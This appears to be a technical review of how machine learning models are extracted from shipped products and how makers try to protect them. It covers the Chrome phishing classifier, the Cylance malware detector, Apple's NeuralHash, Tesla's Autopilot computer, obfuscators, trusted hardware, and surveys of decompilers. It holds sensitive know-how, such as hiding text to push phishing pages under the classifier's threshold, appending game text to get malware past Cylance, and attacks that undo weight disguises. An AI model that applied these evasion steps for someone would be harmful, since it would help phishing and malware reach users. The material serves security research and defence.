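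The older percentages are a poor guide to how well companies protect language models on phones. Owners have more reason to encrypt a language model because it is expensive to train, but many of the models that run on phones are already public. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, for example, so a thief gains nothing by extracting an unmodified copy from a phone. A company's private adaptation of such a model would be more worth stealing.

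The imaginary door lock, which is also absent from these samples, might have a phone app that is easier to get than the lock. The NXP training slides mentioned earlier show face data passing from a phone app to a door. Suppose the app sends the finished list of numbers that represents a resident's face. Lists produced by different networks are not comparable, so the app's list must come from the same network that the lock uses. That network must be either in the app or on a server that the app contacts. If it is in the app, a burglar could get it by downloading the app, without buying or opening a lock.

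## Incidents: what real attackers and investigators had in hand

Outsiders have analysed the models in several well-known products, starting with something anyone could download or buy. In the four product cases below, the outsiders were researchers or independent developers who published their work. These cases show that an attack was possible and how one kind of access led to another, but not how often attacks happen, because researchers seldom write up failures and successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

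### Chrome's phishing filter

Google's Chrome browser warns users about phishing pages, which imitate the site of a bank or another service to steal passwords. It checks addresses against a blacklist and runs a classifier on the user's computer to catch pages not yet on the list. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this classifier.

The researchers had more than binary access, because Google publishes the source code of Chromium, the development version of Chrome. The browser downloaded the model from Google's servers. They used a debugger to compare what the program did on a phishing page and on a harmless one, which led them to the function that computes the score.

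The classifier used logistic regression rather than a neural network, as did the Amazon models that Tramèr and colleagues copied. It had 2,130 rules, and nearly every rule combined a weight with one to four features of a page, such as a password field or a certain phrase. The classifier added up the weights of the matching rules and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Chrome blocked pages that scored 0.5 or more. A page with a total of 1, for example, would score 0.73 and be blocked. One of the rules had a weight of −1.27. If the page also matched that rule, its total would fall to −0.27 and its score to 0.43, and Chrome would display it.

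The researchers could read the weights from memory, but Google had stored the features as hashes, which can't be directly converted back into text. An attacker can still hash a guess and check whether the result matches a stored one. Liang and colleagues tried about 8,000 domain endings, more than two million web addresses, texts in seven languages and many combinations of letters. They recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, enough to read 84.8 per cent of the rules completely.

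They then altered 100 real phishing pages by adding features that lowered the score or removing ones that raised it. Either method got all 100 pages past the filter. Adding six terms to the text of a fake Chase Bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. An attacker can hide such terms from visitors by making them the same colour as the background.

Liang and colleagues suggested using a deep neural network instead. They believed that even an attacker who had recovered the whole network could not work out which changes to a page would alter the result. Google later added a neural network that examines a page's appearance, which Miao, Feng and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, tested in 2023. According to their paper, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Chrome shrinks a screenshot to 48 × 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it to a network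 with 55 hidden layers. The network returns one score for harmless pages and one for each of 18 types of phishing page.

The researchers used Chromium's source code again to find the function that loads the model. They copied the model from memory in case it differed from the file on disk. The model was 3.05 megabytes and in the ordinary TensorFlow Lite format, so they did not need a decompiler. The weights were quantised, but the researchers had the numbers needed to convert them back.

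Miao and colleagues rebuilt the network in software that can calculate gradients, computed small changes to the shrunken screenshot, and spread these over the full-size page. After these changes, all 135 phishing pages that the network had caught got past it. Altering a page took 10.7 minutes on average, without a graphics processor. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out changes in 34 per cent of the altered pages, but also reported changes in 33 per cent of the unaltered ones.

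These tests used a slightly modified Chromium, because the normal browser doesn't run the classifier on pages with local addresses and the researchers did not want to put their pages online. The researchers found that retraining the network on 50 of the altered pages let it catch the other 85. All of those pages were made before the retraining, and an attacker could extract the retrained model and compute new changes.

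Neither paper reports a response from Google. In 2023 Chrome still used the older classifier alongside the new one, and the 2016 method still worked against it.

### Cylance's malware detector

Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. The security firm Skylight Cyber chose it because it was publicly available and well regarded. The firm had the installed program but no source code, and its account, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), describes how it found a way to fool the program.

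The researchers first turned on detailed logging, which showed each file's score. Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852.

They then analysed the program's code. Cylance had obfuscated it, but some revealing names remained, including "EnsembleReader", the component that loaded the model. The model was encrypted, but the decryption method and key were in the same code. The researchers did not need the key at first. They wrote a small program that passed the encrypted model to Cylance's own scoring component, which returned −0.852764 for the altered Mimikatz. DeMistify later used phone apps in a similar way to run models that it could not read.

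Skylight Cyber learned the network's structure by following the calculation. The program turned each file into 7,000 numbers, and three matrices with about 1.86 million weights in total converted these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and then to a single score. Two other discoveries were more useful, so the researchers did not need to understand individual weights.

The first was that many of the 7,000 numbers depended on text inside the file, and an attacker can easily add text without changing what the program does. The second was a list of exceptions that could override the network's score for particular families of programs. One entry had the name of an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had once misclassified the game and retrained the network to treat it as harmless, which might have left the network biased towards text from that game.

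They bought the game, extracted its text and added it to the end of the altered Mimikatz file. The score rose from −852 to 999. After decrypting the model, they compared its list of hashed text with the game's text and reduced the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. Skylight Cyber reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

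CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, lists a reported success rate of about 85 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent from Cylance's own tests. Neither figure is independent, but CERT/CC notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Skylight Cyber did not inform Cylance before publishing, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance responded by changing the model. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it said it had removed the features that were easiest to tamper with and was sending the improvements to customers automatically. In September 2019, about seven weeks after the first report, Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but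 Skylight could not check this.

Of the three software cases, this one is the closest to binary access as the term is used here. An outsider who could only submit files and see whether Cylance blocked them could not have read the list of exceptions, and so would have had no obvious reason to try text from a game.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple was planning to check photos that users uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child sexual abuse images. The check relied on NeuralHash, which turns a picture into a short code, or hash, that should stay the same after resizing or compression. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), a neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a second calculation then turns that list into bits.

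A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found that NeuralHash was already on people's devices. The code had been in Apple's phone software since version 14.3 under obfuscated names, according to Ygvar's announcement, which iHorseHead reposted on a forum in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*. Ygvar converted the network, a MobileNetV3, into a widely used model format and rebuilt the rest in Python. Others could repeat this without owning an Apple device, because the project's instructions, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, start with four files from a recent version of Apple's phone or computer software. Ygvar had to work out how the parts fitted together, but did not have to recover the network from machine code.

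The instructions also show why different pictures can have the same hash. The network produces 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix combines them into 96 totals. The hash records only whether each total is positive (1) or negative (0).

A smaller version can use two numbers, *a* and *b*, and three totals, *a* + *b*, *a* + 3*b* and −*a*. A picture with the numbers (2, −1) gives totals of 1, −1 and −2, so its hash is 100. A different picture with (5, −2) gives 3, −1 and −5, so it has the same hash, which is called a collision. An attacker who has the network can compute changes to a picture that move its totals to the desired side of zero.

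Cory Cornelius constructed a colliding pair from Ygvar's work almost immediately, according to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of unaltered ImageNet pictures that had the same hash. These natural collisions are less alarming than they may sound because, if the search covered the usual 1.3 million pictures, it compared about 845 billion pairs.

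Apple replied that the extracted version was generic and not the final version for iCloud. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), the company also said it had included the algorithm in its software so that researchers could verify it. A second, secret algorithm on Apple's servers would check the pictures only after an account reached 30 matches, and a human would then review them.

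The cryptographer Matthew Green told reporters that he expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with meaningless pictures. MacRumors added that attackers would also need hashes from the database of known images, which were not public. Ygvar's files contained neither that database nor the second algorithm. An attacker with the whole on-device model could therefore fool the first check but could not test a picture against the rest of the system.

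### Tesla's driving computer

In the Tesla case, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin started with the circuit board of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They presented their attack at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of the talk, says the attack gave them full administrative control of the computer and let them extract code, user data and a key unique to that device. They argued that such access could also help people investigate crashes, since the computer holds camera recordings and other sensor data.

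Their fault attack takes place as the computer starts. A security processor loads a certificate from a memory chip and checks its hash against a value stored permanently in the processor. This check normally prevents anyone from running software that Tesla has not signed. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage during the check. If the timing was right, the processor wrongly accepted the false certificate.

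Most attempts failed, but they could be repeated quickly. *Glitching AP4*, a set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on a newer version of the computer. At 33 attempts per second, that is half an hour of attempts, with about one success every six seconds. The researchers measured this on only one chip, and first had to remove components from the board and connect their own equipment.

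Control of the computer did not immediately give them the neural networks, because Tesla's servers send the weights encrypted, along with an encrypted key. One processor on the board decrypts the key, and another decrypts the weights inside memory reserved for the neural network accelerator. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

Kühnapfel and colleagues nonetheless list the weight encryption key as extractable, because it is briefly present in the first processor's ordinary memory. With that key and a copy of the encrypted weights, an attacker could presumably decrypt the weights on another computer. The researchers say their attack threatens Tesla's software "and especially weights", but they do not list decrypted weights among the things that can be extracted. The case therefore demonstrates access to software, data and keys, but only a likely route to the models. The attacker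 would also need the networks' architecture, and no published decompiler handles code for specialised accelerators.

According to the slides, the attack on Tesla's newer computer was mostly the same as on the previous one, and the researchers found no new countermeasures against it.

### Copying through an interface and theft from a server

In 2026, language model developers reported large-scale distillation of their models. Distillation requires only customer access, possibly through many accounts.

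Such reports are harder to check than the cases above, where anyone with the right version of Chromium or Apple's software could repeat the extraction. Evidence of distillation consists mainly of the developer's own records of accounts and queries, which outsiders cannot normally see. These records can show that somebody collected millions of answers in an unusual pattern, but not what they did with them. Linking the accounts to a particular company takes further evidence. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of copying, because both may have learned from the same public text.

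To steal the weights of a model kept only on its developer's servers, a thief has to break into those servers or get help from an insider. Encrypting the stored files protects against disk theft, but it protects less against an intruder who controls a machine running the model, because that machine has to use the decrypted weights. An employee who maintains the system may already have permission to read them. Either way, the thief gets the exact parameters, usually with a file or program that describes the architecture, and does not need cryptanalysis, probes or a decompiler.

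The size of large models does give defenders one advantage, which is more time to notice a theft. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Copying it out over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, compared with less than three seconds for Chrome's phishing-detection network.

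## Tests of protections: encryption, obfuscation and trusted hardware

Cylance and Tesla both encrypted their models, but researchers reported that the keys could be extracted. Makers can also disguise a program's code or keep the network in protected hardware. These measures can change the access an attacker needs, but few of them make theft impossible.

### Encryption and its keys

Encryption stops an attacker who has only the model file, perhaps from a published update, because trying every possible key would take far too long.

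The customer's device, however, has to run the network. An app that works offline must contain the key or some way of calculating it. If the app fetches the key from a server instead, the key still reaches the phone when the app needs it. An attacker who runs the app can also copy the decrypted weights from memory, as ModelXtractor did.

MMGuard, a tool that Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, ties a model to one app. It changes some layers so that they work only with a key, which the app derives from its own signature. A thief who copies the file into another app gets useless answers, and the original app will not run an altered model. These checks slowed model loading by 50 to 69 per cent, or 449 milliseconds on average. MMGuard could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically. But the code that derives the key runs on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study or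 change it. An attacker could also leave the model in its app and use it there, as DeMistify does.

### Flattening the code

FlatD, an obfuscator by Zhang and colleagues, works on networks compiled with TVM. A compiled function consists of blocks of instructions connected by jumps, and decompilers can often recognise an operator by the pattern of its loops. FlatD hides this pattern in three steps:

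1. One dispatcher. When a block finishes, it stores a number for the block that should run next and jumps to a shared dispatcher, which looks the number up in a table. If block 0 originally led to block 1 or block 5, it now stores 1 or 5. An attacker can still rebuild the loops by reading these numbers.
2. Hashed labels. Each block now stores an arbitrary number. The program combines it with a secret value, called a salt, and hashes the result, and the table contains only the hashes. An attacker who knew the salt could calculate the same hashes, so the program works out the salt as it runs, using conditions whose results are hard to predict from the code.
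3. Hidden jump targets. FlatD encodes the table, masks the blocks' addresses and copies the dispatcher into every block. Someone reading the code sees only jumps to addresses that the program has yet to calculate.

Ordinary flattening uses only the first step. Zhang and colleagues compared FlatD with O-LLVM, a common obfuscator that does this, by measuring how many operators BTD and LibSteal still named correctly:

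| Decompiler and program | Unprotected | O-LLVM | FlatD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTD, digit network | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| BTD, digit network, optimised | 100% | 92.3% | 38.5% |
| BTD, VGG16 | 100% | 96.9% | 40.6% |
| BTD, VGG16, optimised | 100% | 91.2% | 64.9% |
| LibSteal, digit network | 100% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| LibSteal, VGG16 | 100% | 40.6% | 9.4% |

The protected programs gave the same answers as the originals on 10,000 images, but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as long to run. Their code, not counting the weights, grew by 13 to 22 per cent.

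To save time, FlatD does not alter the functions that check the dimensions of each operator's data. LibSteal and NeuroDeX use these checks to narrow down the possible operators. FlatD also leaves the weights, the operators' settings and the connections between operators unprotected, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They could not get DnD or NNReverse to run, so their view that FlatD would stop both tools is untested.

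Zhang and colleagues also report no test against an attacker who adapted to FlatD, although anyone can compile public networks with it and train a classifier on the results. They measured only whether operators were named correctly, but BTD can correct a wrong name later from the operator's formula.

### Watching the program run

Flattening works much better against tools that analyze a program without running it than against tools that analyze it as it runs. Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested four general obfuscators and their own tool, NeuroShield, on six networks (*Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, 2025). They attacked the programs with DnD, which analyzes code without running it, and with an extended version of BTD. They used DnD only on the three image networks. The percentages are the share of functions each attack recovered.

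| Obfuscator | Running time compared with the original | Recovered by DnD | Recovered by BTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusor | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 100% | 100% |
| O-LLVM | 1.8 to 7.1 times | 0% | 100% |
| Tigress | 194 to 633 times | 0% | 100% (image), 95% (language) |
| Loki | About 1,700 and 3,700 times; four networks did not finish | 0% | 100% of the two that finished |
| NeuroShield | 1.1 to 1.4 times | 0% | 3% (image), 47% (language) |

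A dispatcher decides which block runs next but adds nothing to the weighted sum, so BTD discards its instructions along with all others that did not contribute to the output. BTD should also discard FlatD's dispatcher and hashes, although Zhong and colleagues did not test FlatD. The general obfuscators mainly slow the attacker down. Recovering the image networks took 38 minutes without protection and almost a week with Tigress.

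Some obfuscators also disguise arithmetic. For example, they can replace the integer sum *x* + *y* with (*x* XOR *y*) + 2·(*x* AND *y*), where XOR and AND compare the numbers' binary digits. The result is the same, but the calculation is harder to recognise as addition. This replacement doesn't work for the floating-point numbers in an unquantised network. Obfuscators can still use it on memory address calculations, but BTD records the finished addresses anyway. It might hide more of the arithmetic in a quantised network, which uses integers, but these tests did not include one.

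NeuroShield instead exploits two assumptions that BTD makes. The first is that each function contains only one complex operator, such as a convolution, so NeuroShield merges two or three complex operators and the simpler ones around them into one function. The second is that any input, even a meaningless one, passes through every real operator, so NeuroShield adds fake operators that run in place of real ones only on unusual inputs. For example, if a value inside the network always lay between 1.5 and 2.5 during training, the protected program runs the real ReLU when the value is in that range, a fake addition when it is lower and a fake convolution when it is higher. BTD's random input will often trigger a fake operator. NeuroShield also reorders loops so that BTD has to record more instructions before any output is complete.

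Genuine inputs can also fall outside the expected range. On new data, the accuracy of one protein-sequence network dropped from 89.3 to 86.0 per cent, while the other five networks lost less than half a percentage point. The code grew by 9 to 202 per cent, and the memory needed for intermediate results by 3 to 42 per cent, which could be a problem on a small chip like the door lock's.

### Would an adapted attacker do better?

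An attacker could avoid NeuroShield's fake operators by using genuine inputs. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers seldom know what genuine inputs look like, because customers often prepare the data themselves before sending it to the network. This argument is more convincing for a hosted service than for a shipped product, because someone with the whole app can give it a photograph and let the app's own code prepare it.

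Zhong and colleagues did not test this attack, but another of their results suggests how well it might work. When they merged operators without adding fake ones, BTD recovered 12 per cent of the functions in the image networks and 62 per cent in the language networks. Merging therefore provides most of the protection for image networks. An attacker would still have to extend BTD to recognise several operators in one formula, which might be possible because the recording contains all their arithmetic.

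Another attempt to get around the fake operators used a program-analysis tool to work out which inputs lead to which path. In five days, the tool fully solved one of 34 functions protected by NeuroShield, compared with 82 of 87 protected by Fusor.

Hiding code structure also does little to hide the data that enters and leaves a function. NeuroScope recognises operators from this data, so flattening should not affect its main step. However, it chooses which functions to observe by looking for nested loops, so an attacker facing flattened code would need to choose them another way, for example by recording every function that runs. Merged operators would be harder to recognise, because NeuroScope was trained on the inputs and outputs of separate ones. Neither FlatD nor NeuroShield reports a test against NeuroScope.

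Obfuscated model files have the same weakness. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2023) presented a tool for TensorFlow Lite files that renames layers, conceals the weights and structure, and adds false shortcuts and extra layers. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, the tool slows the network by about 1 per cent, uses about 20 per cent more memory and adds 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app. A later paper showed that an attacker could still recover the model by inserting code that reports what the program does as it runs.

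That paper proposed a replacement, DynaMO, which links pairs of operators so that neither is correct alone. For example, one operator might use doubled weights and the other might halve the result. DynaMO reduced the share of weights that the attack extracted from 98.8 to 52.5 per cent, but increased memory use by 28 per cent. CustomDLCoder instead turns the model file into C or C++ code, which the maker compiles into the app, so a thief would need to analyse a binary rather than copy a readable file.

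### Placing a network in trusted hardware

A device's owner can still watch obfuscated code as it runs. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this, even if the attacker controls the operating system. The maker can encrypt the model before sending it and have the device decrypt it only inside that environment.

The simplest design runs the whole network inside the protected area, as TZ-LLM does for language models on phones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that TZ-LLM delays the first piece of an answer by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent and slows the rest by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent. But it needs special software to let the protected area use the phone's accelerator, and they know of no widely adopted system that does this for many kinds of model. Without an accelerator, a large network may run too slowly or may not fit into the protected memory.

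Many designs therefore protect only part of the network. DarkneTZ keeps the most sensitive layers inside the trusted hardware and runs the others normally. NNSplitter withholds 0.002 per cent of the weights, which reduces the accuracy of the exposed part to 10 per cent. That accuracy applies only if a thief uses the exposed part unchanged. A better test would let the thief retrain the exposed part, since it still contains nearly all the original weights.

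Other designs let an ordinary graphics processor do the heavy multiplication, but give it disguised weights. Designers choose changes that take little computation to undo, such as rearranging the columns of a weight matrix and multiplying each by a secret number. Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but the protected area would then have to subtract the effect of those numbers from the result, which takes as much work as the original multiplication.

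### How ArrowMatch matches hidden weights

In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang and colleagues showed that their attack, ArrowMatch, can undo such changes if the maker started from a public pre-trained network. ArrowMatch treats each column of weights as an arrow, as Liu, Ouyang and colleagues explain in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Further training usually changes an arrow's direction only slightly, and multiplying the arrow by a positive number changes only its length.

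Suppose a public network has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and private training changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (4.9, 0.2). The protected area triples the first column, doubles the second and swaps them, so the graphics processor receives (9.8, 0.4) and (9.3, 11.7). The attacker compares the exposed columns with the public ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point in the same direction. The first exposed column scores above 0.99 with (5, 0) and about 0.63 with (3, 4), so it must have come from the second public column. The other exposed column matches (3, 4) just as clearly. The attacker then queries the network and uses the outputs to find the columns' correct lengths.

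Five published protections preserved directions in this way. The attack compares a protected network with the public network it began as, so it would not work on a network trained entirely in private. However, many networks in phone apps began as public ones.

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that adds a different multiple of the same secret vector to each column of the weight matrix. This changes the columns' directions, and the protected area needs only one extra multiplication by the secret vector to correct the result. The system took 46 per cent longer than one without disguised weights. Against this defence, ArrowMatch performed hardly better than a black-box attack.

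Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in 2026. ArrowCloak changes each column along a shared secret direction, but only rescales the part perpendicular to it. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, finds this direction from all the columns together, removes it and compares the remaining perpendicular parts with those of the public columns. In tests on six networks, it matched 99.92 to 100 per cent of the columns without queries or training data. The copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs.

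ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. According to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak to look like that problem, which doesn't prove the claim.

Using several secret arrows instead of one makes the attacker's copy worse. On one language network, the copy's agreement with the victim fell from 95.5 per cent with 64 arrows to 48.1 per cent with 512. But the attack still matched almost every column, and each extra arrow adds computation in the protected area.

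Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that many designs combine the same four operations: rearranging columns, rescaling them, changing a few individual weights, and adding a pattern built from a few shared vectors. Their attack, Collapse, works against combinations of all four. These systems regularly change their secret numbers so that an attacker can't collect many observations of the same obfuscation. Collapse compares several obfuscated versions of the same weights and uses the differences to remove the obfuscation. It then corrects the remaining errors by training on a small number of the victim model's answers.

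Zhou, Li and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. On average, it reduced the accuracy of Collapse's copies to about that of a black-box attack, but ArrowCloak had also looked strong against the attack it was designed to stop. The researchers did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise and do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

### Reading encrypted server memory

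ArrowRevelio and Collapse read what the graphics processor receives, without attacking the trusted hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

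The processor encrypts this data, but it always turns the same data into the same encrypted text. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that TEE.fail and two other physical attacks exploit this.

Repeated ciphertexts can reveal a secret even if the attacker can't decrypt them. In a simplified example, a program writes each bit of a four-bit key in turn to the same place in memory, and the attacker records the ciphertexts K, T, T and K. The attacker then knows that the first and last bits are the same and that the middle two have the opposite value. The key must be 0110 or 1001, so only two of the 16 possible keys remain.

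The researchers extracted attestation keys, which a machine uses to prove to others that it is running protected software. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear trustworthy, so a company that sends its model only to machines that pass attestation might send it to the attacker. The researchers also used the keys to bypass attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem.

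These attacks matter most when a company runs its model on servers that someone else controls. The tests did not include phones or microcontrollers, so they show little about whether a similar device would work on them.

### Does each protection require a particular kind of access?

These results suggest that encryption forces an attacker to run the program, trusted hardware forces them to get physical access, and strong obfuscation limits them to querying the model. This rule is useful but has important exceptions.

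If a program contains its own key, as Cylance's did, an attacker who can find the key by reading the code does not have to run the program. A phone's owner can usually take control of its software and inspect an app's memory. The buyer of a device such as a door lock can run its network by standing in front of the camera, but can't read its memory if the maker has closed the debugging port. Encryption could then force the buyer to attack the hardware, as researchers did with Tesla's computer.

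An attacker needs physical access to a network protected by trusted hardware only if the whole network is inside that hardware and no software attack works. ArrowRevelio needs control of the device's ordinary software but no probe. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists software attacks on the hardware's protections, including CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, and HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights in 2024 by observing encrypted data. AMD later added a feature to stop software from reading such data, but TEE.fail still works because it records the data outside the processor.

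No obfuscator has been shown to limit an attacker to queries, and none can do so for every possible program. NeuroShield comes closest in these tests, but BTD still recovered almost half of the functions in the language networks that NeuroShield obfuscated. Even perfect obfuscation would allow unlimited queries, which could be enough to copy a small ReLU network.

### After a theft

A maker can reduce the damage from a theft by giving each device slightly different weights, so that an adversarial example made on one device is less likely to work on another. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the length of each row of weights but slightly changes its direction. The row (3, 4), which has length 5, might become (3.25, 3.8) on one device and something else on another.

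In their tests, this stopped 68.7 per cent of attacks transferred from one device to another, compared with 22.3 per cent for the best alternative, and reduced ordinary accuracy by about 1 per cent. An attacker who bought many locks could try to average out the differences between them. The method suits locks better than phone apps, because a lock's maker can write different weights into each unit, whereas everyone downloads the same app package.

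Watermarking doesn't prevent theft either, but it can help an owner prove it. THEMIS changes selected weights in a finished model so that the model gives prearranged answers to certain secret inputs. If a rival's product gives the same answers, the rival probably copied the model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that the watermark worked more than 80 per cent of the time and that THEMIS could add one to 327 of 403 Google Play apps. Without labelled data, THEMIS reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 12.8 per cent.

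A thief can disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles inputs and outputs. The owner also needs to see enough of the suspect product's outputs to recognise the watermark, and a rival's door lock, for example, would show only whether the door opens.

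## Surveys and taxonomies: is binary access realistic, and is it neglected?

Surveys of model theft usually group attackers by what they can access, but few have a clear category for someone who holds a compiled program. Studies that fit none of the categories are easily overlooked, and the resulting short list can look like evidence that hardly anyone works on the subject.

### Where a compiled program fits

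Nayan and colleagues divide attackers into app-based, device-based, communication-based and model-based types. The app-based attacker gets an app's files from a store, or through a weakness in a device, and looks for a model file among them. Suppose the maker of the imaginary door lock publishes a software update in which the network exists only as machine code. Someone who downloads the update has the same access as the app-based attacker but will find no model file.

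If they run the program under a debugger, they resemble the device-based attacker, who searches memory for a decrypted model in a known format. A network compiled ahead of time may not be in such a format in memory, so this category doesn't fit well either. If they send the program pictures and train a copy on its outputs, they become a model-based attacker. Someone with the same download can therefore fall into three of the four categories, none of which describes decompiling a network.

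Huang, Zheng and colleagues divide attackers into three categories in their 2026 review of AI on phones. An input-level attacker controls the data the network receives, a model-level attacker has access to the stored model, and an execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the running program. They place REDLC, a neural network decompiler, at the model level. By the same definitions, BTD and NeuroDeX would belong at the execution level, because they record what a program does as it runs. Yet all three tools try to recover a neural network from a compiled program.

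The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* includes an overview of attacks on machine learning, adapted from an older scheme. The overview recognises only two attacker capabilities, control of the training data and control of the test data (the inputs to a finished model). It lists model theft under control of the test data, which fits a remote attacker who chooses queries. It does not cover an attacker who reads the weights out of a program, because that attacker controls neither kind of data.

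NIST's terms white-box, grey-box and black-box classify attackers by their knowledge of the model rather than their access to it. An attacker who decompiles the lock's update goes from black-box to grey-box without gaining any new access.

The words "binary" and "compiled" also cause confusion. Anwar and colleagues count ONNX and LiteRT files as binaries, although both are model file formats that list operators and weights. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* states that TensorFlow Lite compiles models and so forces an attacker to rebuild them from optimised binary code. But a TensorFlow Lite file is a description that an interpreter reads, which is why the tool REOM could convert most such files directly. The review concludes from REOM's success that compiling a model is pointless once an attacker can calculate gradients. REOM's results can't support that conclusion because it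 never had to analyse machine code.

### Counting the studies

Nayan and colleagues list 25 works on model extraction. They looked for the code for each and gave two graduate students up to a week per project to reproduce the published results.

| Category | Works listed | Code available | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-based (two of these are also device-based) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Communication-based | 14 | 3 | 2 |
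| Model-based | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The communication-based works, which are mostly side-channel attacks, are more than half of the list. But the students could reproduce only two of them, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how many attacks an outsider could carry out.

None of the 25 works decompiles a compiled network. The list gives "decompile" as a method for all four app-based works, meaning that they unpack an app and search it for model files. The survey's introduction also mentions decompiling as a way to extract models, but cites an unrelated paper on colloids, presumably by mistake. None of the survey's 140 references is to a neural network decompiler, although Liu and colleagues had published one, BTD, at the same conference a year earlier.

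The survey's scope partly explains this omission, since it concentrates on Android apps and devices with ARM processors, and BTD handles only x86 programs. But DnD supports ARM and is also missing. The survey treats compiling networks as a defence. Nayan and colleagues list Xiaomi's MACE and a similar tool, m2cgen, which can turn models into code in more than ten programming languages. They consider such conversion effective against large-scale extraction, but don't mention the tools researchers have built to reverse it.

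Huang, Zheng and colleagues list ten model-stealing attacks from nine papers, and only REDLC decompiles a network. DeepCache also targets compiled networks, but it watches the cache instead of reading the code. REDLC takes programs compiled with TVM, identifies the operators and their settings from the disassembled code, and produces a model that an attacker can train further. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, REDLC recovered 18 common models with 99 per cent accuracy. Adversarial examples made with its help reduced the victim models' accuracy by 88.65 per cent on average.

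That review was more systematic than the other two. It searched the Scopus database for papers from 2019 to 2025, found 260 distinct publications, and kept 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. REDLC is again the only decompiler for machine code.

However, the search found only papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference", "mobile AI" or "TinyML". The title and abstract of BTD contain none of them, because Liu and colleagues write about "executables". The 17 attack papers also omit *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a prominent study of models in more than 46,000 phone apps. Since the search missed such a major paper on its own subject, it can't show how little research exists on decompilers.

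The hand-picked lists are no better for this purpose. Only three of the nine papers behind the list by Huang, Zheng and colleagues are among the 25 works in the older survey, and the two lists have no side-channel attack in common. Both surveys cover a much wider subject than decompilation, and their authors chose examples to illustrate it. Nayan and colleagues state that there are so many papers on attacks that use queries that they describe only the important ones.

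A different selection of papers would give a very different impression. By the end of 2025, researchers had presented at least seven tools for recovering networks from compiled programs: NNReverse, LibSteal, DnD, BTD, REDLC, NeuroScope and NeuroDeX. The 2024 survey also lists seven model-based attacks, but that doesn't mean the two fields are the same size. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* covers more than 100 papers on model-stealing attacks and defences up to 2023, and reports that in the vast majority of the attack papers, the attacker trains a substitute model.

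Decompilation is also a younger field. Most of the literature on model stealing dates from 2016 or later, according to the same survey. Liu and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper in October 2021 and called it the first to propose reverse engineering compiled networks. They noticed the parallel work on DnD only while preparing the final version. Three of the seven tools date from 2024 or 2025, and other researchers have built the obfuscators FlatD and NeuroShield to resist such tools.

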